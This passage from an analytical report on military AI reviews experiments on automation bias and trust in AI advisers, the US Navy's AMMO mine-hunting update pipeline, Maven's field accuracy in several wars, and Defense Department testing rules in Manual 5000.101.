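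*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77 | 52 |
| Changed answer after advice from an extensively tested adviser | 8.5 | 11.7 |
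| Changed answer after advice from an adviser still being tested | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Followed wrong AI advice in easier rounds (adjusted estimate) | 8.3 | 18.2 |

The last row adjusts for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear. The cadets were much better at the task, while the public did little better than guessing during practice, and the adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The public sample also came from nine countries and answered three years earlier than the cadets.

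Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' sensitivity to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Thorough testing is a good reason to rely on a system in real procurement, but in this experiment the adviser labelled as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other, so favouring its advice could not help. The result shows that a label can change behaviour even when it is uninformative.

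The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. Their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, which should be about 524, so they seem to include trials in which cadets already agreed with the correct advice and had no reason to switch.

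In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon. Each officer watched 12 live-looking video clips of about 20 seconds and decided in each whether to shoot an approaching person. Some clips carried labels imitating those of an AI system, and some of the labels were wrong.

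Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect. The trainees made enough mistakes for correct labels to have helped. On the sharper clips in one series, they decided correctly an estimated 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle, but only about 29 percent when the person held a camera (both figures are derived from the statistical model). The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. On the sharper clips in the other series, for example, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.39.

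### Confidence displays, explanations and training

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment with about 200 people, participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI displayed high certainty, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Displayed certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of the advice did (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.12 for certainty and 0.03 for correctness). Clinicians may react similarly. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low displayed confidence reduced trust and agreement and made diagnosis take longer.

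These changes do not always improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often but decided no better, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. This could easily happen with sonar, since a half-buried mine is hard for both the classifier and the sailor to recognise. Vague wording may be worse than a number. In another experiment the paper describes, hedged language made people accept less advice overall without making them more accurate.

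Users' confidence in their own judgement also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 81.8 percent of cases when they were least sure of their own, and in 35.9 percent when they were most sure. Only 27 people took part, but the result suggests that sailors who are confidently wrong will be the hardest for a display to correct.

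The evidence that explanations affect trust is weaker. In the experiment that varied explanations, the explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured behaviour in simulated parole decisions. Its 48 participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 percent of cases without explanations and 56.6 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305).

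The Israeli result may be compatible with these findings. Details about a target give an officer something to check, which an account of how a model works may not. Software could similarly show the length of an acoustic shadow for a sailor to measure. Still, Raees and Papangelis found no dependable remedy in their review. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

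The evidence for training is indirect. Kahn and colleagues did not assign training at random, so West Point's courses may not explain the cadets' results. They cite a review that found the most effective designs make users check an output independently. Other research suggests practice with known answers could help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that people's acceptance of advice depends more on observed accuracy than on stated confidence.

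A navy could test whether practice helps sailors judge when to trust a classifier. It would give half the sailors practice on old recordings, telling them after each answer whether the classifier was right, and then test all of them on new recordings. It would have to repeat the practice after retraining the classifier, because experience with one version can mislead sailors about where the next one fails.

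### Reliability or fit

These experiments compare advice with a known answer, but a plan may not have one. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is therefore too narrow a basis for trusting AI that makes plans or predicts an enemy's intentions. He accepts reliability as a standard for classifiers because operators can check whether an object is a tank and developers can correct the model. A commander cannot check a plan this way, because the best available plan may fail and one based on a false pattern in the data may succeed.

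Pfaff's second argument, that people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, also applies to classifiers. Improving a classifier can therefore make its operators worse at catching the remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. Suppose crews never reject a correct answer. If version 14 correctly classifies 95 percent of contacts and crews catch 60 percent of its errors, the team is right 98 percent of the time. If version 15 correctly classifies 97 percent but crews catch only 20 percent of its errors, the team's accuracy falls to 97.6 percent.

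Pfaff therefore proposes judging how well people, machine and setting fit together. Commanders would ask whether the combined system presents the situation clearly, produces plausible explanations, and revises them as evidence arrives. In his monograph *Fighting with Data*, he imagines software that flags an unusual spacing between enemy vehicles. Soldiers suspect either a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable, and look for radio signals and supply movements that would favor one explanation. The software's first output is useful because it starts this inquiry, even if nobody can yet say whether it is right or wrong.

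The opposing view is that trust can be calibrated only against something measured. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a presentation for Pentagon testers, distinguishes trust, which is in a person's mind, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. If no one has measured the system, commanders have no basis for judging whether they trust it too much or too little. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to use AI only for tasks on which testers have validated it, and calls for extra scrutiny of predictions about human behaviour, which are much harder to validate than predictions of a missile's path.

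The metric that Pomales and Charnetzki propose scores development practices, such as whether users can report errors, but a planning tool developed with good practices may still give bad advice. Fit is harder to measure. Commanders who judge fit by their own experience may favour software that shares their assumptions, and they may not face enough similar decisions in a war to discover the mistake.

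Testers could narrow the disagreement by measuring how the whole team performs. In repeated exercises, they could compare staffs with and without the software against the same opposing force. They could also check how well calibrated a plan's forecasts are, such as a 70 percent chance that an enemy column will reach a bridge by morning. These exercises would test fit against a measured baseline, but only for the kinds of enemy and terrain they include.

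Speed is easier to measure but less informative. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that machines in one exercise produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams without them. The extra options help only if officers can tell which are good.

Reliability remains the natural starting point for mine hunting because an object either is a mine or is not. Pfaff presents fit as an addition to measures of reliability. In practice, this means measuring how well the sailor and classifier perform together, as well as how well the classifier performs alone.

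### What laboratory tasks cannot reproduce

Kahn and colleagues put some pressure on participants by giving them only seven or ten seconds and hiding parts of the aircraft. But the cadets faced no penalty for a wrong answer, and they received a small course credit for completing the survey. A sailor who dismisses a real mine may lose the ship. Fear of that could make the sailor check more carefully or accept every alarm, and an experiment without real danger cannot show which would happen.

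Extreme stress may also change how people use correct information. Kahn and colleagues describe the USS Vincennes disaster as a case of unwarranted rejection, in which the crew overrode a system that had correctly identified an airliner. Ding also points to the lack of an altitude-rate display. An experiment could vary the display and keep the task the same, but could not recreate the crew's belief that they were under attack.

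Participants in the aircraft task also answered alone, with no superior who had already chosen a target and no unit rule on how long to spend on each one. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes an interview with an Israeli officer who used Lavender, a system that suggested people as targets in Gaza. The officer described spending 20 seconds on each and contributing only "a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting that such accounts were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, a commander's rule may matter more than any individual's automation bias, and experiments on single participants would not measure its effect.

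Results from the aircraft task are also hard to apply to months of use, because the task had only ten rounds and half of the advice was wrong. A sailor who reviews thousands of contacts with a classifier that is nearly always right may become less careful. A navy could measure this aboard ship by adding simulated mines that the classifier had missed to the real contacts without telling the crew, then removing them from the mission record. If one contact in 200 were such an error, a test of 60 errors would take 12,000 contacts, or about 33 hours of viewing at ten seconds each. If the crew caught all 60, the navy could be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the crew accepts less than about 5 percent of such errors.

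## Evidence from fielded systems: mine hunting, Maven and other cases

Records from real missions could answer questions that laboratory tasks leave open, because operators face real danger, fatigue and enemies. The US Navy has built most of the feedback loop for its mine-hunting drones, and US forces have used the Pentagon's Maven software in several wars. Officials and contractors have published many figures on the speed of both systems but very few on their accuracy.

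### Project AMMO

Before 2022 the Navy already used learned models to find mines in data from underwater drones, but it had no good way to monitor or improve them after deployment. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by one of the project's contractors, says that software updates had to wait for hardware maintenance. In an earlier case study, Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, Commander Eli Ford, of the Navy office responsible for underwater explosives, said that when drones came back from a mission, the Navy needed to update their software with what had just been learned.

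In 2022 the Navy turned to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which reviewed 30 commercial proposals and gave prototype agreements to five companies under a project called AMMO. The five supply tools for machine learning operations (MLOps), the work of tracking, changing and redeploying models, but don't build the recognition models themselves. ExecutiveBiz, summarising a DIU announcement from June 2024, names Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the developers of those models.

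| Company | Part in the pipeline |
|---|---|
| Domino Data Lab | A shared cloud workspace that connects the other tools and keeps three contractor teams' data apart |
| Weights & Biases | Developers' tools, of a kind that records training runs and compares versions |
| Arize AI | Monitoring of data and models, and clustering of images to find new targets |
| Fiddler AI | Alerts when images differ from the training data, and explanations of individual errors |
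| Latent AI | Fitting of models to a drone's computer, and delivery of updates over the air |

Latent AI reports that its software cut the models' power use by 20 percent and made them run four times faster, both useful on a battery-powered drone. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* illustrates the explanations with sonar images of planes that a model misclassified as ships.

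The main public test took place in autumn 2023, during a Navy exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. Drones collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider set of threats, and the pipeline returned the updated models to the operators. DIU reported that the tools cut the time needed to update a model by 97 percent. By April 2024 each company had deployed its part of the prototype, according to Verdict (2024), and the project then moved towards production.

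DIU officials also told Bloomberg in 2024 that the technology had helped halve seabed search time, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and ended two days sooner. Crews could send a new model to a drone when it surfaced, instead of lifting it out of the water. These are real savings if they hold up, but Bloomberg's report doesn't include the original crew sizes or the results of searching the same area without the software. A search can also take less time because it is less thorough.

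Spending on the project has grown quickly. DIU's contracts with all five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that Domino alone received $16.5 million in April 2025 through a Pentagon programme for buying new technology faster. A year later the Navy awarded Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to Stone, writing for Reuters.

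Most of that sum depends on later decisions, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026*. The Navy has ordered one year of work for $16,596,632 and may extend the contract by a year up to four times. The total reaches $99,745,337 only if the Navy uses every option. The notice describes software for systems across the department and mentions neither AMMO nor mines. The link to mine hunting comes from Reuters and from Domino, which says the contract will take the technology beyond mines.

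The award came while the Navy was clearing the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". The case was hypothetical, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately available to comment.

The clearance provides almost no evidence about the classifier. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that surface and underwater drones searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, and that divers or robotic craft then destroyed suspected mines. The International Maritime Organization said in June that Iran had laid about 80 mines, but the only confirmed sighting came from a Pakistani survey vessel in May. The numbers of mines the drones found and missed are not public, and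 it is unclear whether any of the drones used a model that AMMO had updated.

### What the published speeds measure

The figures for AMMO's speed come from DIU and from the companies that built the tools. They describe different parts of the process.

| Source | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, on the 2023 exercise | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
| DIU officials, to Bloomberg | Deploying an updated model to a drone | 6 months | Under a week |
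| Domino Data Lab | Retraining a model on a wider set of threats | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab | Deploying a model to a drone | 6 months | 6 days |

The first two rows probably refer to the same improvement. Domino treats retraining and deployment as separate steps, but its blog post also refers to a single six-day cycle. The whole process now takes 12 days instead of 18 months if one step follows the other, or six days if both fit into the same cycle.

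Other accounts give different figures. A 97 percent cut from six months would leave five or six days, which matches most of the table. But Latent AI reports both that cut and an 18-fold reduction, which would leave about ten days. A summary of Domino's case study on CaseStudies.com gives two weeks for retraining and two weeks for deployment. The differences may come from separate trials or later improvements, but every account describes a process that has become much faster.

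When the six days began matters more. They could have started when a new mine was first reported, when analysts finished labelling the images, or when training began. The choice could change the result by weeks, because a diver may need that long to identify an object on the seabed. Exercise organisers know what they laid, so they can supply the labels at once. Fiddler AI says in a separate announcement that the 97 percent figure came from a live demonstration of the prototype, which may have had the same advantage.

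None of these sources gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, before or after an update. Commodore Shaun Lieb said his task force, which used the system, could update models quickly "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance". He may well have had test results to support that confidence, but neither the Navy nor the vendors have published any.

### Why update time is not reliability

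How much a faster update helps depends on how good the new model is. Suppose a navy surveys a different area every week for a year, and each area contains ten mines. The enemy has just switched to a new type of mine, and the current model finds six in ten of them. If a model that finds nine in ten arrives after 26 weeks, the crews find 390 of the year's 520 mines, compared with 465 if it arrives after one week.

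If the faster process leaves less time for collecting and checking data, and the early model finds only seven in ten mines, the crews find 363 mines, fewer than with the slow process. The early model would have to find about 7.5 in ten to match the slow process over the year. The best argument for frequent updates is that a navy could release an early model and improve it later, but it would still need to measure each version to know that it was improving.

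Because AMMO delivers updates in days, the sailors who report a fault can also test the correction on the same seabed while they still remember the problem. When an update takes six months, they may have left the ship before anyone corrects the fault. The published accounts show that the Navy can now run such tests, but not how often the corrections work.

### Maven's accuracy in different places

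Maven has the longest field record, but the name covers both a project and a software system. Project Maven, which began in 2017, trains computer-vision models to detect objects in images. Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, displays those detections on a map along with other intelligence and lets users assign weapons to targets. It now also includes large language models, which summarise documents and answer questions. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. A wrong point on the map could come from an incorrect location in one of those sources or from a vision model misclassifying a truck, and these are different faults.

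Most of what the public knows about the detection models comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she described the first deployment, in Somalia. The software assessed each frame of drone video separately, so its marks flickered on and off. In ordinary video at 30 frames per second, a model that finds an object in 80 percent of frames would miss it in six frames every second. The marks distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software.

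Maven then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them. The analysts began using the software again and adjusted how it marked objects, because a solid blob could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder and a box would not. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. A success like this can persuade users to keep a system, but it does not show how often the system is right. More than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong, according to Kraus's (2026) book review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

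*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review, gives the clearest figures on changing conditions. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review does not define success. A 30 percent rate would mean that the models missed seven in ten people if success means recall, or that they made more than two false detections for every true one if it means precision.

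An older comparison found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. These figures are out of date, because US forces left Afghanistan in 2021 and computer vision has improved greatly since then. CSIS reports that Maven Smart System has become much better since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no detection rate. The Pentagon has not published a recent one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar places has closed or only average performance has risen.

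### What the war in Ukraine supplied

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 produced many pictures of Russian equipment in combat, so it is a test of whether the shortage of data ends once a war begins. The most detailed public account is of American models that US forces used on Ukraine's behalf.

At first the models performed poorly, having trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast with an automatically generated transcript, that the US targeting staff gathered more satellite images and asked companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the models overnight. After training on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, the models began to find vehicles. The 18th Airborne Corps was by May regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", a term that avoided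 calling them targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

This is the best public example of the full feedback loop working in a war. Users noticed a failure, developers retrained the models after new data arrived, and users then found them more helpful. But the counts do not measure the models' accuracy. Some of the 267 locations that analysts sent may have been wrecks or farm machinery rather than tanks, and the analysts used many sources besides the models. No one has published the share of locations that Ukrainian forces confirmed.

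The war also solved only part of the data problem, because images still had to be labelled. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. At ten seconds an image, labelling them would take one analyst about 28 hours, or ten analysts just under three. Overnight retraining is therefore possible with enough people, but once images are plentiful, the number of people available to label them becomes the main constraint.

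A large set of images can also have little variety. A column of tanks on one road produces thousands of pictures of similar vehicles in the same weather, much as the Polish sonar team obtained thousands of labels from three objects. A model trained on those pictures may do well on the next column but poorly on a camouflaged tank in summer woodland. Retraining on images of tanks in Ukraine would also do little to help a model find people in the Philippines.

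Tanks on a road are also a favourable case because they are large, numerous and visible from above, and people can often confirm what they are. A war supplies far fewer examples of mines, which each side hides and a crew may never identify. War therefore eases the data shortage much more for common, visible equipment than for rare or hidden threats.

Even then, developers may not be able to use what the armed forces collect. In GovCIO's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, US officials speaking after the 2026 war with Iran described access as the main obstacle. Robert Shaffer of US Space Command said the hardest part was putting AI on the right secure network and giving it the material it needed.

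### Operation Epic Fury

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was the largest known use of Maven. CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported that users of Maven Smart System processed 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, so this figure measures how much people used the system rather than the quality of the results.

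The comparisons with earlier wars are inconsistent. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two comparisons may use different baselines, and neither isolates Maven's effect. US forces in 2026 also had different aircraft, weapons and prepared target lists from those of 2003.

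CSIS also quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the efficiency of an Iraq War targeting cell that drew on more than 2,000 staff. However, this compares exercises with a war, and it doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct.

Accounts of the language model's role also differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. A source familiar with the model's military uses told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still drove the targeting process. Manson likewise told Bateman that language models were speeding up decisions but were not finding targets through computer vision. The model's role affects which tests are relevant, because testers can find false summaries by checking the original reports but need images whose true contents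 are known to find missed vehicles.

One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers working around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each target, while two would have had less than three minutes. Planners had probably vetted many of the fixed targets before the war. The number of reviewers is secret, so the pace alone does not show that people checked the targets carelessly. But at this pace, even a small error rate can produce many errors. A 1 percent error rate across 13,000 strikes would mean 130 that did not hit what the planners intended.

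People also now have fewer chances to catch errors. Manson told Hendrix that people acted at six points in the decision cycle she studied in 2023 and 2024. With Maven Smart System, computers replaced people at three of those points, and a person only supervised at a fourth. Kraus quotes an officer from the book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), and approvals given that way would make poor training labels.

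The White House said that all the targets were legitimate military targets. Journalists documented destroyed civilian facilities, and critics blamed targeting errors on over-reliance on AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The gravest known case is a strike on a school in February 2026 that killed nearly 200 people. A review of Manson's book in Inside Story suggests that the AI may have worked as intended and that commanders may have accepted a high risk to civilians, but it also notes reports that US intelligence databases were out of date.

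Each explanation would call for a different remedy. A vision model can correctly identify a building without any information about who uses it now. If an old record listed the school as a military site, even frequent retraining of the model would not have prevented the strike, but a current database or a new check by an analyst might have. The public evidence does not establish which explanation is right.

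### Drones at sea and plans in the air

Maven's models have been less successful on drones. The Pentagon wanted cheap drones that could recognise Chinese warships without a radio link, because an enemy could jam the signal. Developers adapted models that had searched satellite images for tanks, and trained them on a huge new collection of images of Chinese vessels. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw videos in which the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones.

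The algorithms arrived late, and engineers struggled to install them on many different makes of drone. These problems mattered more than a shortage of data. Some manufacturers preferred their own models, although Manson understands that they had trained these on less data. On small boats, spray on the camera lens sometimes made an algorithm lose track of a ship. AMMO includes a company that fits models to particular hardware, and the trouble with these drones suggests why that work should be a separate step in the pipeline.

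Supporters of such drones argue that errors matter less at sea, where a weapon that misses hits water and civilian ships may have had time to leave. That could justify a lower standard for one stretch of ocean in wartime. The argument would not apply where neutral or friendly ships remained, and the drone would have to distinguish between the two situations.

Manson also describes a test in which an autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it out to sea. It capsized the towing boat and turned towards the captain in the water. The testers stopped and introduced new safety procedures. Better training images would not have prevented this, because the failure was in control rather than target recognition.

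In an Air Force experiment, software chose which aircraft and weapons to use against a target. It produced a course of action in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. But Major General Robert Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, even though clouds can block the heat signal these weapons follow.

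The software was almost 100 times faster, but checking its plans does not speed up in proportion. If it offers 30 plans and an officer needs two minutes to check each, checking them all takes an hour. Checking only the software's three top-ranked plans would take six minutes and still save time, provided at least one of them was viable. A fair trial would therefore time each team until it had a plan that experts judged workable, and count the plan's remaining faults.

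The cloud error is also relatively easy to fix. Developers can give the software the weather forecast and add a rule that excludes unsuitable weapons, without collecting thousands of new examples. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programmes, favours limiting AI at first to narrow tasks where officers have a good sense of what the answer should look like. This makes errors easier to notice, but it confines the software to problems that officers already understand fairly well.

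### Errors of models, data and people

The feedback loop can correct a model only when the model or its training data caused the error, but accounts of military AI often call any bad outcome an AI failure. The table sorts the cases above by immediate cause and adds two from Afghanistan that involved no AI. In 2001 a targeting device ran out of battery, and when it restarted, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own. The resulting strike hit the Americans who had called for it. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians.

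| Case | Immediate cause | Would retraining a model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor detection in snow and of damaged tanks, Ukraine, 2022 | Model: unfamiliar inputs | Yes, and it apparently did |
| Flickering marks, Somalia | Model and display | Partly; linking detections between frames would also help |
| Lost tracks after sea spray | Sensor | Partly, with training images of wet lenses |
| Late or incompatible software on drones | Process | No |
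| Autonomous boat turning on a captain | Control software or procedure | No |
| Infrared weapons in cloud | Planning software: missing factor | Perhaps, but a weather rule is simpler |
| School strike, Iran, 2026 | Not established; possibly old data or accepted risk | Not if either of those was the cause |
| Reset coordinates, Afghanistan, 2001 | Equipment design and training | No |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | Human targeting decision | No model was involved |

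Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team used the Kabul strike to argue for AI, saying that the civilians would have lived if Google's withdrawal from the project had not delayed the technology. Better detection might have helped, for instance by flagging a child near the vehicle. But the claim is a guess about one event, chosen because people failed in it. A fair comparison would require running the software on recordings of many strikes and surveillance missions, including those in which people were right, and counting both the errors it would have prevented and the new ones it would have introduced.

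Case selection also distorts the table. People can easily overlook a model error when the model misses something, but they notice a capsized boat at once. The share of model errors among the known cases is therefore a poor estimate of their share in the field.

### Secrecy and selective release

Maven's budget is secret, and the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. Central Command has confirmed that it used AI tools against Iran but did not name Maven Smart System when it described them to Manson. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that a classifier missed tilted cylindrical mines would lay them that way. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether officials are withholding good results for security reasons or because the results are poor.

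The two interviews and three reviews cited here on Maven all draw on Manson's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Her book is unusually detailed and describes many failures, which makes it more credible than a press release. But Kraus notes that readers may wonder whether the people who gave Manson access sometimes showed her a curated view.

For AMMO, the most detailed accounts come from companies that sell the tools. Fiddler AI and Latent AI both advertise the 97 percent reduction, although five companies contributed to it. The Navy also changed how it delivered software to drones during the same period. Because no comparison left out one of the tools, no one can say how much of the gain came from monitoring, from faster training or from sending updates by radio. Weights & Biases (2024) announced that DIU had recognised it for completing the prototype. This confirms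 that the company delivered its part, but doesn't show how much that part contributed.

Officials also choose when to release results. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, missed it, and made no statement about the projects' status. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon had extended Maven beyond targeting to logistics, readiness, supply-chain and budget data. Success in combining data from many systems is weak evidence of accuracy in each of these uses.

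The Navy could release useful evidence without revealing a weakness, since it would not have to name the mines or the place. After an exercise with replica mines, it could run the old and new models on the same recordings and publish how many mines each found, how many false alarms each raised per square kilometre, and how long the update took from the first report. Congress and allied navies would learn more from knowing, for example, that the old model found 41 of 60 mines and the new one found 52 than from another figure for the speed of an update.

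## What official rules require and what auditors have found

Since December 2024 the US Defense Department has had a binding manual on testing AI-enabled systems before and after they enter service. It requires many of the precautions a navy would want before releasing version 15, including test data that developers never see. It is harder to tell whether programmes follow the manual, because the department has since cut the office that wrote it and public audits cover few systems.

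### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. It also covers live-fire testing, which examines how well a system attacks and survives attack. For AI, live-fire tests must include attempts to poison the model's data or fool the model.

The manual distinguishes four sets of data.

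| Dataset | Purpose | Can developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model, never judging its operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting settings | Yes |
| Test | Assessing the finished model, with developers and testers using the same examples | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | No |

The independent test set must represent operating conditions and include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data, and the test agency must withhold the set from developers. For a mine-hunting classifier, the set might contain recordings of replica mines in a rocky strait that the developers have never surveyed.

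A programme could comply with a much weaker independent set. The manual bars any "common instance" between this set and the others but doesn't define "instance". If it means an image, new images of the same three objects, like those in the Polish sonar experiment, would qualify. The set may also consist entirely of synthetic data. The manual gives no minimum number of targets and no required detection rate, so the statistical strength of the evidence depends on each programme's test plan.

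The manual's wording on expanding the independent set is also weak. Test agencies "must" withhold the set, but a set that becomes more comprehensive over time is only listed among the things that model testing "may include". A navy that never added the mines its crews had found could therefore argue that it had followed the rules.

The provisions on people are more demanding. Testers must evaluate the model together with its operators and the rest of the system. The evaluation covers the operators' workload, whether they can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, including when the system leaves its performance envelope. A high score on stored sonar images would not satisfy these provisions because it doesn't measure how sailors work with the system.

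Evaluation must continue after a system enters service. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. Test organisations must help detect data drift promptly and support ways of returning the system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Test plans must state how often developers retrain the model and what regression tests they run.

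The manual focuses on supervised learning. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The department intends to add both when test procedures for them mature.

### Binding rules and guidebooks

The department does not appear to have amended or replaced the manual. In March 2026 the operational test office (DOT&E) still listed it on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. This is weak evidence, since official web pages can be out of date. The manual may yet change, because the department's AI strategy of January 2026 ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its push for speed.

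The AI guidebooks that the department published in 2025 are advisory. In slides for a webinar on them, CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to do it. A programme can therefore ignore a guidebook's advice on adversarial search without breaking a rule, though that would be a questionable choice.

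The Department of Defense's AI guidebook is also meant for a different stage, developmental testing, which helps engineers find and correct faults while they build a system. Its guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) covers the same stage. In mine hunting, developers might run version 15 on stored recordings as a developmental test. In an operational test, an ordinary crew would use it to search an area where testers had laid replica mines. A model can pass the developmental test and fail the operational test if the crew ignores its alarms.

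The most detailed advice on AI is therefore in documents that programmes may disregard. CSIAC's slides list a future instruction on developmental testing. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department issued a manual on the cyber part of such testing in March 2026.

### Who may stop a release

A programme's milestone decision authority, a senior official whose rank depends on the programme's size and importance, decides whether it moves forward, and no single tester can veto a new model. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves developmental test strategies for some of the largest programmes and advises on others.

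DOT&E has more independence, because its director reports to both the Secretary and Congress. For systems on its oversight list, it reviews test plans and approves any departure from the manual. Under Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The programme does not have to pass, so the Secretary can still buy a weapon that DOT&E has judged ineffective, although Congress will have the director's report.

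These controls suit a ship or a missile better than a classifier that developers update every week, because releasing a new version involves no decision about production rates. Under the manual, the programme manager has to write a plan with criteria that trigger further operational testing once a system is in service. An update that met none of those criteria could go ahead without such a test. The criteria therefore matter more than any later approval, and the programme manager who drafts them also has to deliver the system on time. DOT&E can object when it reviews the test strategy for a listed programme, but for other programmes the armed service that wants the system does the checking.

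### The January 2026 strategy

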